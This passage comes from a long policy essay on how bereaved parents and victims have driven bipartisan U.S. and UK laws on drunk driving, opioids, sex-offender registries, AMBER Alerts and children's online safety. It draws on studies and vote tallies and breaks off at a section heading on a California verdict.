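The samples are much larger than those in the early donation experiments, and the effect appeared for liberals and conservatives alike. It is moderate in size. (The paper also gives a pooled figure of 1.86, but the largest difference that one can work out from its printed means is about 1, so the individual studies are a better guide.)

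Two further studies are directly relevant to bereaved parents. In one, with 255 people, an experience of harm earned more respect than a relevant but harmless experience, such as taking a firearm safety course. In the other, with 408 people, respect depended on how close an opponent was to the harm. Opponents who had suffered themselves scored 5.08, those with a friend or relative who had suffered scored 4.66, and those who had only read about someone scored 4.21. Having a friend or relative who had suffered therefore gave about half the advantage of having suffered personally. Lamb had both kinds of claim to respect, as an injured survivor and as Laura's mother.

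Kubin and colleagues think personal experience earns respect because it is hard to doubt. People can answer a statistic with another statistic, but not a woman's statement that her daughter is dead. In a study of 508 people, participants doubted a claim most when an opponent used facts to support a moral position. When participants agreed with the other person, or when the subject was a topic like kitchen blenders, facts earned as much respect as experience.

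That last result makes the experiments an odd fit for drunk driving, where hardly anyone defended the other side. They are more relevant to contested issues such as guns, where both sides can gain the same advantage. One of the experiences Kubin and colleagues used was that of a man who had used a gun to protect his family from an intruder. They measured respect, but not whether anyone changed their mind.

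The closest comparison to a committee hearing is also discouraging. Kubin and colleagues coded 137 television interviews in which CNN hosts questioned conservatives or Fox hosts questioned liberals. Hosts treated guests who relied on experience as somewhat more rational (a correlation of 0.20), but relying on experience had no significant overall effect on respect. When the comparison was with a scientist, experience had an advantage of only 0.12 standard deviations. Politicians seem to believe that attacking a victim is much more damaging than attacking an expert. If they are right, such a small difference in private respect can't be the main reason. The more likely reason is the reaction of the watching public, which none of these studies measured.

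### Deaths in every district, before and after 1980

Drunk driving also supplied potential witnesses almost everywhere. The official count of alcohol-related road deaths for 1982, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is 26,173. The House of Representatives has 435 districts, so the average was

26,173 ÷ 435 ≈ 60 deaths per district,

or more than one a week. The totals for 1983 and 1984 in Infoplease's *U.S. Driving Fatalities, Total and Alcohol-Related* come to about 57 per district in each year. During a single two-year term, the average member of either party gained well over a hundred newly bereaved families.

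These figures are generous. The CDC counts a death as "alcohol-related" if any driver, pedestrian or cyclist in the crash had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.01%, and NHTSA uses a statistical model to estimate missing test results. According to the New York Review essay, fewer than 30% of drivers in fatal crashes were tested, and the total included some 2,000 drunk pedestrians hit by sober drivers. A stricter count, of crashes in which someone had reached 0.08%, gives 23,246 deaths, or 53 per district. If only one in five of those people had been outside the drunk driver's car, a typical district would still have had about 11 families a year whose loss resembled the Lightners'.

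The state figures suggest that few districts had hardly any deaths, which an average alone could not show. Vermont and Wyoming, which had one House member each, recorded 70 and 118 alcohol-related deaths. Utah had 120, even though alcohol played a part in only 41% of its road deaths. Neither party could therefore treat drunk driving as a problem only in the other's districts.

But the same was true long before anyone acted. A 1968 report by the epidemiologist William Haddon and A. Benjamin Kelley estimated that drinking contributed to 25,000 road deaths a year. That is 57 per congressional district, almost exactly the number in the early 1980s, yet Lerner writes that the country largely ignored drunk driving for another decade. So neither the number of victims nor their spread can explain the change, though both would have helped a movement once it existed. Reinarman's study of MADD similarly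 described great suffering as possibly "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful movement.

### Whom the campaign blamed

Political fashion explains some of the change. Reinarman stressed how well MADD's message suited the Reagan years, when the government was treating drug use as a failure of personal responsibility and telling young people to "just say no". Early on, MADD hired a direct-mail firm that used a list of Christian recipients, which gave the group a conservative audience alongside the activists on the left.

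The sociologist Joseph Gusfield argued in his 1981 book, *The Culture of Public Problems*, that researchers and officials had turned road deaths into a "drama of individualism" about a "killer drunk", according to *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research* (Moore, 2017). They traced crashes to the moral failings of one motorist and paid less attention to institutions or the physical surroundings. Gusfield saw this as a political and ethical choice, and thought the same deaths could have been described in other ways.

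The choice suited business. According to the New York Review essay, car makers welcomed the campaign because it supported their view that bad drivers, not unsafe cars, caused crashes. Alcohol producers came to support Lightner's efforts too, and television networks could broadcast her story without offending advertisers. *A Critical Analysis of Moderation Advertising Sponsored by the Beer Industry*, by DeJong, Atkin and Wallack, suggests that brewers were motivated by fear that beer would acquire the stigma of cigarettes. Anheuser-Busch's advertisements about moderation apparently served to present its brands as respectable products for responsible adults. This illustrates Christie's sixth condition, quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Nils Christie's 'Ideal Victim' applied* (2015), that the victim must "be weak enough not to become a threat to other important interests."

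Two comparisons support this reading. The first is with the Center for Science in the Public Interest, which was campaigning against the alcohol industry's advertising in the same period. Reinarman contrasts its language of policy and social welfare with MADD's stories about victims and offenders. The second is with air bags. In 1977 the Department of Transportation had predicted that air bags or automatic seat belts could prevent 12,000 deaths a year, about 28 per district. The Reagan administration withdrew the rule that would have required them while Reagan was denouncing drunk drivers. In 1983 the New York Review essay found no grassroots movement lobbying for air bags, although the people who died for lack of one also had parents.

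Blame and corporate opposition probably explain part of that silence. Another reason is that after an ordinary crash, a family could seldom be sure that an air bag would have saved the person they had lost. Cari Lightner's mother knew who had killed her daughter, but the 12,000 remained statistical victims even after they had died, and no parent could testify with confidence at a hearing that their child was one of them.

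Industry support helped the movement at the start, but the movement could later succeed without it. In July 1984, over the beverage industry's strong opposition, Reagan signed a law under which states would lose highway money unless they set the minimum age for buying alcohol at 21.

### Critics and Lightner's departure

From early on, critics tended to dispute the campaign's numbers and remedies but not to attack the mothers. The New York Review essay, for example, described the harm from drunk driving as staggering, but argued that the standard death toll was exaggerated, that arrests were too rare to deter anyone, and that the crusade would do no better than Prohibition. That forecast was too pessimistic. By the CDC's figures, alcohol-related road deaths fell by 30% between 1982 and 1992. (Lerner states that they had dropped to 17,000 by 1985, but the official total for that year was 23,167.)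 Safer cars and roads probably don't explain the whole decline, because road deaths that did not involve alcohol rose over the same ten years, from about 17,800 to 21,000.

Lerner collects some of the harsher attacks that came later. In 2000 a spokesman for the American Beverage Institute complained that the restrictions were making outcasts of responsible social drinkers, and in 2002 *Modern Drunkard* magazine called the activists a gang of "liberty-squashing fascists." Even that article conceded that the group had begun with good intentions. The critics objected to what the organisation had become, and by then they could cite its founder in support.

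Lightner had left MADD in 1985. Shmoop's *Candy Lightner in History of Drugs in America*, a study guide, quotes her complaint that it had become "far more neo-prohibitionist than I had ever wanted or envisioned." She said she had meant to fight drunk driving, not alcohol. The libertarians were making almost the same charge, but it was much harder for MADD to dismiss when it came from Cari's mother. In Arlington Magazine's *An Impaired Motorist, a Child Lost and a Mother's Fight*, 44 years after the campaign began, she said she wished she had never started MADD.

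MADD survived the loss of its most famous messenger because it had many others. Crashes continued to leave parents bereaved in every state, and those parents could join MADD's chapters. Cindi Lamb, by then Cindi Lamb Wiley, was still campaigning in 2016, when WTOP found her outside a Maryland Senate committee room, waiting to testify for another drunk-driving bill.

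## How damage to families and towns crossed party lines: opioids

Opioid addiction damaged towns as well as families. More children went into foster care, ambulance crews struggled to keep up, and small towns faced costs they had not budgeted for. A fatal crash, by contrast, devastates a family but leaves the local hospital, school and town budget much as they were. The wider damage from opioids gave legislators another reason to act, even if they had never met a bereaved parent.

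### Deaths, foster homes and ambulances

The epidemic began with the prescription painkiller OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma, owned by the Sackler family, introduced in 1996. Purdue persuaded doctors to prescribe it for ordinary chronic pain, partly by falsely claiming that fewer than 1% of patients became addicted. Heroin, and then the much stronger synthetic opioid fentanyl, later killed growing numbers of people. Arteaga and Barone (2025), in *Republican Support and Economic Hardship*, found in court records that Purdue first concentrated its marketing on cancer patients, then looked for other customers in the same areas. This allowed them to separate the epidemic's effects from those of other causes, such as lost factory jobs. For each standard deviation increase in an area's 1996 cancer death rate, the area had extra drug deaths by 2017 equal to 46% of the average before the epidemic.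 More of its residents also received disability benefits and food assistance.

Opioids killed 47,600 Americans in 2017. That is an average of

47,600 ÷ 435 ≈ 109 deaths per congressional district,

almost twice the figure for alcohol-related road deaths in 1982.

After falling for more than a decade, the number of children in foster care rose by 10% between 2012 and 2016, from 397,600 to 437,500. It grew by more than half in Alaska, Georgia, Indiana, Minnesota, Montana and New Hampshire, according to *Substance Use, the Opioid Epidemic, and the Child Welfare System* (Radel, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018), a study for the federal health department. Four of those states voted for Donald Trump in 2016 and two for Hillary Clinton. In the average county, a 10% rise in the overdose death rate was associated with a 4.4% rise in the rate at which children entered foster care. Opioids were not the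 only cause, since hospital visits for alcohol had a slightly stronger link with foster care than hospital visits for opioids did.

Radel and colleagues also drew on interviews with 188 caseworkers, judges and other local professionals. They said relatives had often taken the children in during earlier drug epidemics, but now several generations of a family might be using drugs. Many of these communities had also lost hospitals or schools. The study included Cabell County, West Virginia, where more than two dozen people overdosed in the largest city, Huntington, in one afternoon in August 2016.

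Politicians were nevertheless slow to respond. Arteaga and Barone found that House members hardly mentioned the epidemic in speeches until 2015, nor candidates in campaign advertisements until 2020, although newspapers and television had covered it from the start. As with drunk driving, thousands of deaths a year did not produce a political response by themselves.

### What Congress agreed on

The Comprehensive Addiction and Recovery Act of 2016 (CARA) authorised grants for treatment and wider access to naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 114th Congress* (2016) shows that it first passed the Senate by 94 to 1. The House Democratic Cloakroom's *Friday, July 8, 2016 Daily Floor Review* (2016) lists the House vote on the final text as 407 to 5. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2016) shows that 44 Democrats, 46 Republicans and two independents voted for it in the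 final Senate vote, and two Republicans against.

The SUPPORT Act of 2018 expanded treatment and prevention further, and Congress renewed it in 2025. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday June 4th 2025* (2025) gives the House vote on the renewal. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 dealt with penalties, and The Lobby's *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025), a bill tracker, lists its votes. The final tallies were:

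| Law | House | Senate | House votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, 2016 | 407–5 | 92–2 | 1% |
| SUPPORT Act, 2018 | 393–8 | 98–1 | 2% |
| SUPPORT renewal, 2025 | 366–57 | no roll call | 13% |
| HALT Fentanyl Act, 2025 | 321–104 | 84–16 | 24% |

CARA was easy to support because it committed little money. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC, 2016) reported that Democrats in both chambers complained about the lack of funding for the programmes CARA authorised. But a federal budget deal in March 2018 included $4.6 billion for the epidemic, so the parties eventually agreed on spending too.

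Kim, Morgan and Nyhan (2020), in *Treatment Versus Punishment*, tested whether House members were more likely to sponsor a drug bill in the year after deaths in their district rose. They followed 1,243 members between 1983 and 2016 and compared each member with the same member in other years, so fixed differences such as party could not explain the result. They also accounted for changes that affected a whole region in a given year.

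In an average year, 1.1% of members sponsored a bill on treatment or prevention. A large rise in a district's opioid deaths (two standard deviations) increased a member's chance of doing so by 1.5 percentage points, more than doubling it. Kim and colleagues found no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

This is the best evidence that damage close to home moved members of both parties. But members sponsored such bills in only about 140 of 13,003 member-years, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the parties. It also cannot separate the influence of bereaved constituents from that of strained services or local news.

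### Parents as witnesses

Bereaved parents campaigned for CARA. Tonda DaRe, an Ohio mother whose daughter Holly died of a heroin overdose, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2016, less than two months before the first Senate vote. The short titles in LegiScan's *US SB524* include Lali's Law, named after Alex Laliberte, a young Illinois man who died of an overdose, and the Jason Simcakoski PROMISE Act, named after a Marine veteran who died in a veterans' hospital.

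Other parents confronted the people they blamed. Purdue had filed for bankruptcy in 2019. At a video hearing in the bankruptcy court in March 2022, more than two dozen bereaved relatives and people who had survived addiction addressed three members of the Sackler family, who listened but did not reply. One mother played a recording of the emergency call she had made after finding her son dead.

The families disagreed about what to accept, even from such an unpopular opponent. The proposed settlement would have protected the Sacklers from further civil lawsuits over opioids in return for billions of dollars. Ed Bisch, whose 18-year-old son had died in 2001 after taking OxyContin, opposed that protection. A group representing many other victims supported the deal because it would pay for compensation and treatment. The Supreme Court rejected the settlement in 2024, and a bankruptcy judge approved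 a revised one, worth about $7.4 billion, in November 2025.

As fentanyl took over the illegal market, new family groups formed. Many of the dead thought they were buying a different pill, and their parents often call these deaths poisonings instead of overdoses. Calling a death a poisoning presents the victim as blameless, as Christie's ideal victim has to be, and the dealer as a killer. James Rauh founded Families Against Fentanyl after his son died, and campaigned for the government to classify the drug as a weapon of mass destruction. Families have also given photographs of their dead to the Drug Enforcement Administration, which displays them at its headquarters in an exhibit called "Faces of Fentanyl".

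### Which victims received sympathy

Twenty-five years earlier, Congress had responded very differently to crack cocaine. Between 1983 and 1995, cocaine and opioids killed almost equal numbers of Americans, but crack attracted far more attention. Kim and colleagues note that 64% of Americans named drugs as the country's most important problem in 1989. In December 2018 only 2% did, although overdoses had killed more than 70,000 people the year before. In a single year at the height of the crack alarm, 30 House members introduced bills to punish drug users. Republicans demanded fines and prison for users in their 1992 platform, but in their 2016 platform they called for agreement on the bill that became CARA.

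Both parties had largely supported the harsh response to crack. This complicates the theory that sympathetic victims create bipartisan causes, because fear of drug users had united the parties without such victims.

Many observers explain the change by race, since Americans thought of crack users as Black and opioid users as white. Kim and colleagues found some support for this. A rise of two standard deviations in a district's white drug deaths made its member 1.3 percentage points more likely to sponsor a treatment bill, but a rise in Black deaths had no such effect. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant for sponsoring a bill, but not for cosponsoring one.

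Another explanation is that Americans had come to see addiction as an illness. El-Sabawi, in *What Motivates Legislators to Act*, cites a 2014 poll in which 67% of respondents, and 51% of Republicans, wanted the government to focus on treating users of drugs such as heroin or cocaine instead of prosecuting them. This shift may explain why Congress treated opioids more gently than crack, but it cannot explain why white and Black deaths in the same years had different effects. El-Sabawi accepts that race probably mattered but calls it an incomplete explanation, because earlier overdose epidemics had also affected white Americans. On this account, legislators chose a health approach because of local needs, voters' preferences and lobbying by interest groups. White and middle-class users also fitted Schneider and Ingram's idea of a group that deserves help.

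Experiments suggest that race also affects support for treatment. In *How the Identity of Substance Users Shapes Public Opinion on Opioid Policy*, de Benedictis-Kessner and Hankinson varied the details and photographs in news stories about opioid users. Readers were more supportive of treatment when the user shared their race. The user's gender and the kind of place where they lived had no such effect. In *The Political Effects of Opioid Addiction Frames*, Raychaudhuri, Mendelberg and McDonough varied both the user's race and how sympathetic the story was. They warn on The Journal of Politics Blog that support for publicly funded treatment may fall if the media show more users from minorities, even in sympathetic coverage.

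That warning has become more relevant. Black Americans have died of opioid overdoses at a higher rate than white Americans since 2020, according to Fair and Just Prosecution's *Correcting the Record* (2025). *A Kinder, Gentler Drug War?* (Beckett and Brydolf-Horwitz, 2020) found that the drug war had eased only modestly, and that racial gaps in drug arrests and imprisonment had narrowed but were still large, so police and courts had not simply become lenient once the victims were white.

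Sympathy for people with addictions also has limits that are not about race. McGinty, Gutkind and colleagues (2026), in *Public Views About Opioid Overdose and People With Opioid Use Disorder*, surveyed 1,552 Black and white adults in April 2025. Of these, 38% were unwilling to have someone with an opioid addiction as a neighbour, and 58% to have one marry into their family. People may receive a mother who has lost a child to opioids much more warmly than they would have received the child while alive.

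### Clinics, families and votes

Many people who support opioid treatment object to a clinic near their home. In *Concentrated Burdens*, de Benedictis-Kessner and Hankinson (2019) asked a national sample about proposed clinics and varied the distance from the respondent's home. Support was lower for closer clinics across the political spectrum. The same conflict arises over other local burdens, including data centres.

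In the survey described in Political Science Now's *How Self-Interest and Partisanship Affect Public Opinion about Opioid Treatment Policy*, most respondents supported funding treatment by moving money from richer places to poorer ones, but fewer supported taxing each community according to its overdose rate. Lower-income Republicans had a financial reason to support the first scheme, which reduced the gap between the parties by more than half. Even so, party had almost twice the effect of self-interest on support.

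During a dispute over a treatment site in Philadelphia, de Benedictis-Kessner and Hankinson (2024) suggested that a city could get round local vetoes by spreading clinics across its neighbourhoods through a process like the one Congress uses to close military bases. An independent commission draws up a list of bases and Congress votes on the whole list, so no district can save its own. Without some such arrangement, wealthy areas can keep clinics out, and poorer areas with less power to object get more than their share.

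Bereavement does not necessarily make people more politically active. Kaufman and Hersh (2020), in *The political consequences of opioid overdoses*, combined Connecticut death records, obituaries and voter files to find 1,972 registered voters who had shared an address with someone who died of an opioid overdose between the 2012 and 2016 elections. They compared these voters with 705 who had lived with someone who died young of cancer. Statewide turnout in November 2016 was about 65%. Turnout was about 10 points lower in the overdose households and 8 points lower in the cancer households. In the primary, only the overdose households voted less, by about 4 points. Parents who testify to Congress may therefore be unusual among the bereaved.

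The study's best-known finding is that Republicans in overdose households were more likely to leave their party (7.4% did, compared with 5.6% of Republicans statewide). But the same share left in cancer households, so there is no reason to think that opioids in particular changed their minds. The comparison with similar Republicans who had suffered neither loss is also weak evidence, because 6.3% of them left, a difference of about four people if a fifth of the 1,972 voters were Republicans. Overdoses had a more distinctive effect on independents. In overdose households, 7.7% of them joined the Democrats, compared with 5.9% of similar voters and 4.9% in cancer households.

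Hard-hit communities as a whole moved the other way. Arteaga and Barone estimate that by 2022, extra exposure to the epidemic in areas with a cancer rate one standard deviation higher had raised the Republican share of the House vote by 4.5 percentage points, although the damage began in both parties' districts. The two results can both be true, since Connecticut is a single state and most voters in a damaged town have not lost someone they live with. Those voters may have been responding to economic decline, or to conservative news outlets, which covered the epidemic more than liberal ones did, especially where more people were dying.

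### Dealers and the border

Purdue was a convenient target for both parties. Most fentanyl comes from criminal groups in Mexico, so the debate moved to dealers, prison sentences and the border, issues that had divided the parties before. State legislators' social media posts already showed this change between 2016 and 2019, with Democrats writing increasingly about holding drug companies accountable and Republicans about stopping the illegal trade.

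Voters are similarly divided over responsibility, though they agree about the harm. In McGinty and colleagues' survey, 83% of conservatives and 93% of liberals called opioid deaths a very serious problem. But 88% of conservatives and 70% of liberals thought people who use opioids had a lot of responsibility for reducing the deaths. For drug companies, the figures were 66% and 83%.

The HALT Fentanyl Act permanently put chemical variants of fentanyl in Schedule I, the most restrictive class of drugs. Anyone who traffics 100 grams of them faces at least ten years in prison. An earlier version passed the House in February 2025 with 98 Democratic votes (Washington Examiner, *Stricter penalties for fentanyl-related drugs passes House with bipartisan vote*, 2025). More than 100 Democrats, about half the party's House members, voted for the final bill in June (Washington Times, 2025), so the main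 disagreement was among Democrats.

Outside Congress, too, the argument over penalties does not exactly follow party lines. Fair and Just Prosecution, which works with reform-minded prosecutors, argues that criminal penalties do not reduce drug use. *Why Laws that Equate Drug Distribution to Murder Are Counterproductive*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reaches much the same conclusion. It criticises laws that let prosecutors charge someone with homicide for supplying a fatal dose, even if the supplier was a friend who used the same drugs. Charges under such laws more than quadrupled between 2011 and 2016.

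Kim and colleagues found that legislators added their names to more bills punishing drug use after opioid deaths in their districts rose. Local deaths may therefore increase support for punishment as well as treatment. The study excluded bills aimed specifically at distributors, so it does not settle whether these deaths make legislators tougher on dealers.

Support for treatment has also become less unanimous. Only eight House members opposed the final SUPPORT Act in 2018. ProPublica's *House Vote 715* lists 37 members who opposed a renewal bill in 2023, and 57 opposed the one that passed in 2025. Those 57 were 27 Republicans and 30 Democrats, so large majorities of both parties still supported the bill. Opioid deaths had also fallen by then, from 83,140 in 2023 to 54,743 in 2024. President Trump signed the renewal on 1 December 2025. Two weeks later he signed an order designating illicit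 fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction, as Rauh's group had asked.

Bereaved parents are active on both sides of the opioid debate. Anne Fundner, whose 15-year-old son died after taking fentanyl in 2022, told the 2024 Republican convention that she blamed Democrats who supported open borders. Denise Cullen, whose son died of an overdose in 2008, helped found Broken No More, a group of bereaved families that opposes homicide charges for people who supply drugs. Both women have the standing of a parent who has lost a child, and a legislator who opposes one can vote with the other.

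## Why children are the strongest case: laws named after victims and online safety

Opponents of a victim-led movement can often reply that the victims share the blame, as police officers implied about Ella Bandes after a bus killed her. They can almost never say this about a young child. Children are weak and blameless, as Christie's ideal victim must be, and the law treats them similarly. A child below the age of consent cannot legally agree to sex, a minor can usually get out of a contract, and courts in some American states presume that a child under seven cannot be negligent.

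People may still blame someone other than the child, usually the parents. Many more people would ask why a father let his daughter keep a phone in her bedroom than why a mother let hers visit a neighbour across the street. Campaigns about online harm therefore start from a slightly weaker position than campaigns about kidnapping, and they face a much stronger opponent.

### Adam, Megan and Amber

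Adam Walsh was six when he disappeared from a department store in Hollywood, Florida, in July 1981. Two weeks later, fishermen found his remains. His parents, John and Revé Walsh, lobbied Congress to act. In 1982 it gave parents the right to have a missing child entered in the FBI's national database, and in 1984 it funded a national centre for missing children. In 2006, exactly 25 years after Adam disappeared, President George W. Bush signed the Adam Walsh Child Protection and Safety Act, which set national standards for registers of sex offenders. Police had not yet established who killed Adam, so nobody knew whether a register would have saved him.

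The remedy fitted the harm more closely in Megan Kanka's case. In July 1994, a neighbour with two earlier convictions for sexual offences against children raped and killed the seven-year-old in New Jersey. Her parents said they would have kept her away from him if they had known about his convictions. About three months later, New Jersey passed a law requiring the authorities to tell residents about dangerous offenders nearby. Congress passed a federal Megan's Law in May 1996, with a House vote of 418 to 0.

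Amber Hagerman was nine when a man pulled her off her bicycle in Arlington, Texas, in January 1996. A passer-by found her body four days later. Broadcasters in the Dallas area then agreed to interrupt their programmes with descriptions of abducted children and their abductors, and other states copied these AMBER Alerts. Congress backed a national network in the PROTECT Act of 2003.

Crimes like these are very rare. A survey for the Justice Department estimated that there were 115 "stereotypical" kidnappings in the United States in 1999, meaning roughly that a stranger or slight acquaintance killed the child, demanded a ransom, kept the child overnight or took the child far away. That is

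115 ÷ 435 ≈ 0.26 per congressional district,

or one a year for every four districts, compared with about 109 opioid deaths per district in 2017. Most members of Congress who voted for Megan's Law can't have been responding to a recent case at home. These laws are therefore better evidence than the drunk-driving or opioid laws that a few named victims can move both parties without widespread local damage.

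But the campaigners also had an ideal opponent in sex offenders, who fit Schneider and Ingram's "deviant" group even better than drunk drivers do, since they have no lobby and hardly anyone identifies with them. The remedies also looked cheap to Congress, which left much of the work to the states. The states were less enthusiastic once they had to pay, and nearly two decades after the Adam Walsh Act, fewer than half had substantially met its standards.

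### Whether these laws protect children

The laws on sex offenders combine registration, which requires offenders to give the police their address and other details, with notification, which makes those details public. Prescott and Rockoff (2011), in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, studied the two separately by comparing reported sexual offences before and after states introduced each measure. Their data covered ten years and 15 states, according to University of Michigan News' *Study casts doubt on sex offender notification laws*.

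Registration seemed to reduce offending. Prescott and Rockoff estimated that, with a register of average size, reported offences fell by about 13%, or 1.2 a year per 10,000 people, from an average of about nine. The fall was in offences against people the offender was likely to know, such as neighbours, as one would expect if the police were watching local offenders more closely.

Notification apparently deterred people who were not yet on a register, presumably because they feared public exposure. But Prescott and Rockoff found that it may have made registered offenders more likely to offend again. A man whose neighbours, landlord and employer all know about his conviction may lose his home and his job, and then he has less to lose by going back to prison. This effect matters more in states with more people on their public registers. Prescott explains that the laws' whole purpose was to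 help families avoid known offenders, so more reoffending by those offenders would be close to the opposite of what supporters wanted.

A 2008 study by Kristen Zgoba and colleagues compared offenders released in New Jersey, Megan's home state, before and after the law took effect. It found no detectable difference in how often they committed new sexual offences. By 2007 the law was costing the state's counties nearly $4 million a year.

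Defenders of notification laws can fairly point out that deterring new offenders is a real benefit, and that reported offences are an imperfect measure. If publicity makes victims more willing to go to the police, reports could hold steady or rise even as offending falls. Defenders also argue that parents have a right to know who lives next door, whatever the effect on crime. That argument is sound for the parents who use the information, but it doesn't address the harm to other people's children if notification does increase reoffending.

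Some bereaved parents have criticized these laws. Patty Wetterling's son Jacob was 11 when a masked man abducted him in Minnesota in 1989, and the 1994 federal law that first required states to keep sex offender registries was named after him. She later argued that such laws had grown too broad and treated too many different offenders alike. Her criticism, like Lightner's of MADD, was difficult to dismiss as indifference to victims.

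The evidence on AMBER Alerts is also disappointing. Timothy Griffin and colleagues examined 448 of them in *Does AMBER Alert "save lives"?* (2016). The alert contributed to the child's recovery in about a quarter of cases. But the abductors in those cases were often parents or other relatives, and the cases closely resembled others in which the child came home unharmed without the alert's help. Timing is one likely reason for the poor results. A study for Washington State's attorney general found that about three-quarters of abducted children who are murdered die within three hours. Before an alert can go out, someone has to notice the child is missing, call the police and convince them that it is an abduction. In earlier work, Griffin and Monica Miller had called the system "crime control theater", meaning a measure that appears to protect people but does little to protect them.

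The Justice Department counts more than 1,200 children recovered through AMBER Alerts, and defenders add that an angry parent can be dangerous too. They are also right that a study of 448 alerts could easily miss a small but worthwhile effect. In the 1999 survey, roughly 40% of the kidnapped children died, fewer than 50 a year. Since an alert costs little, a system that saved two or three of them would be worth having.

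### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Parents who blame social media for a child's death are up against companies whose products billions of people use every day, but their campaign in Britain still led to a law. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north-west London, died in November 2017. Her family found that Instagram and other platforms had been showing her a lot of material about self-harm and suicide, and her father, Ian Russell, began speaking publicly about it in early 2019.

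The inquest ended in September 2022. In her last six months Molly had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, and some 2,100 of them concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. An executive from Meta, Instagram's owner, told the hearing that many of the posts were safe for children to see. The coroner, Andrew Walker, disagreed. He found that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the effects of online content, and that this content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way." This gave her father, Ian Russell, an official finding about what caused her death, when campaigning parents can usually offer only their own belief.

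The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023 and covers far more than the material Molly saw. It applies to search engines and to almost any service on which users can see one another's posts. Ofcom, the communications regulator, estimates that more than 100,000 services fall under the Act. They have to deal with terrorism, fraud, drug dealing and child sexual abuse, and pornography sites have to check their visitors' ages.

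Part of the explanation is that the government was already working on internet safety when Molly died. It had published its first proposals a month earlier, and its 2019 plan already covered terrorism and disinformation. The law was also easy to extend because it requires services to assess and reduce a list of risks, and a minister can cover another harm just by adding it to the list. Campaigners for other victims asked for additions, and few of the requests were easy to refuse. For example, the Act makes it a crime to send flashing images to people with epilepsy. This provision is named after Zach Eagling, a boy whom trolls had targeted in this way.

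Most of the posts Molly saw were legal. An earlier version of the bill would have required the largest platforms to address legal but harmful material for adults as well. Ministers dropped that duty in November 2022 in response to free-speech objections, but kept the protections for children.

As the law widened, it affected more people who had no connection with the original harm. When age checks began in July 2025, more than 500,000 people signed a petition for repeal, and Nigel Farage's party, Reform UK, promised to abolish the Act. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, replied that Farage was on the side of predators like the television presenter Jimmy Savile. Such accusations are supposed to deter politicians from opposing child-safety laws, but Farage did not retreat. Ian Russell, meanwhile, thought Ofcom was applying the Act too timidly, and had told the prime minister that January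 that Britain was "going backwards" on online safety.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

The American counterpart has been before Congress since February 2022. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wrote the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) around a "duty of care". Under this duty, platforms would have to take reasonable care in designing their services to prevent harms to minors such as depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Bereaved parents carried photographs of their children around the Capitol, and in July 2024 the Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3. House leaders never brought it to a vote, and it died when that Congress ended. The record looks very different from that of the earlier laws:

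| Measure | Vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Megan's Law, 1996 | House 418–0 | Became law |
| PROTECT Act, 2003 | House 400–25, Senate 98–0 | Became law |
| KOSA, 2024 | Senate 91–3 | No House vote |
| KIDS Act, 2026 | House 267–117 | Not law by early December 2026 |
| KOSA, 2026 | Senate committee, unanimous | Not law by early December 2026 |

The House wrote its own bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. It requires "reasonable policies" on harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, but has no duty of care. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), a committee approved the bill in March 2026 on a party-line vote, and Democrats joined only after a compromise that let states keep stricter laws. The House then passed it under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Of the 384 members voting, 267 supported it, 11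 more than needed.

Blumenthal had already declared the revised version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). In August the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA again in a unanimous vote (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). Each chamber had now supported a child-safety bill without accepting the other's.

A legislator can therefore help to stop the law that grieving parents want without voting against them, by supporting a weaker bill. Opponents of the House bill can also claim to be defending children, because many of them think it is too weak. Roll Call reported that Mary Graw Leary, a law professor who spoke at a briefing by critics, argued that the bill would shield companies in court. Bereaved parents have made it politically risky to oppose child safety in general, but they cannot make it as risky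 to oppose a particular clause.

### Objections behind the near-unanimous votes

Free-speech critics object to a duty of care because nobody can say in advance which posts will make a teenager anxious. A company that risks a lawsuit over a harmful post, but risks nothing by deleting a harmless one, will delete too much. A discussion among people recovering from eating disorders might disappear along with posts that encourage the disorders. Roll Call's *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement* (2026) reports that speech groups and most of the technology industry oppose the duty for this reason, and that the lawmakers who wrote the House bill left it out partly because they doubted it would survive in court. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, criticizes the House bill too, because it objects to letting the government redesign the places where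 people talk.

The bills also raise a privacy problem. Neither requires companies to check ages, but both protect users whom a platform "knows" to be minors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, expects platforms to protect themselves by finding out everyone's age, probably with identity documents or facial scans. Adults would then lose some anonymity too.

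LGBT organisations raised a more partisan concern. The first version of KOSA let state attorneys general enforce the duty of care, and more than 90 groups warned in 2022 that conservative officials could use it against websites about gender and sexuality. In a video that circulated in 2023, Blackburn named protecting children "from the transgender in this culture" as a priority shortly before discussing the bill, though her office denied any connection. After the sponsors removed the states' power to enforce the duty, several large groups, including GLAAD, dropped their opposition in early 2024. Some conservatives similarly feared that a federal regulator under a Democratic president might act against anti-abortion posts. Voters in both parties agree that children need protection but disagree about which material harms them.

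The companies have also lobbied heavily, whereas sex offenders have no one to lobby Senate leaders for them. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, across all subjects. A photograph in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) shows Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in the Capitol on 26 March 2026 after a meeting in the Senate majority leader's office. Nobody has shown that lobbying stopped the bill, and sincere objections would have slowed it anyway.

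### The California verdict and the Meta settlement

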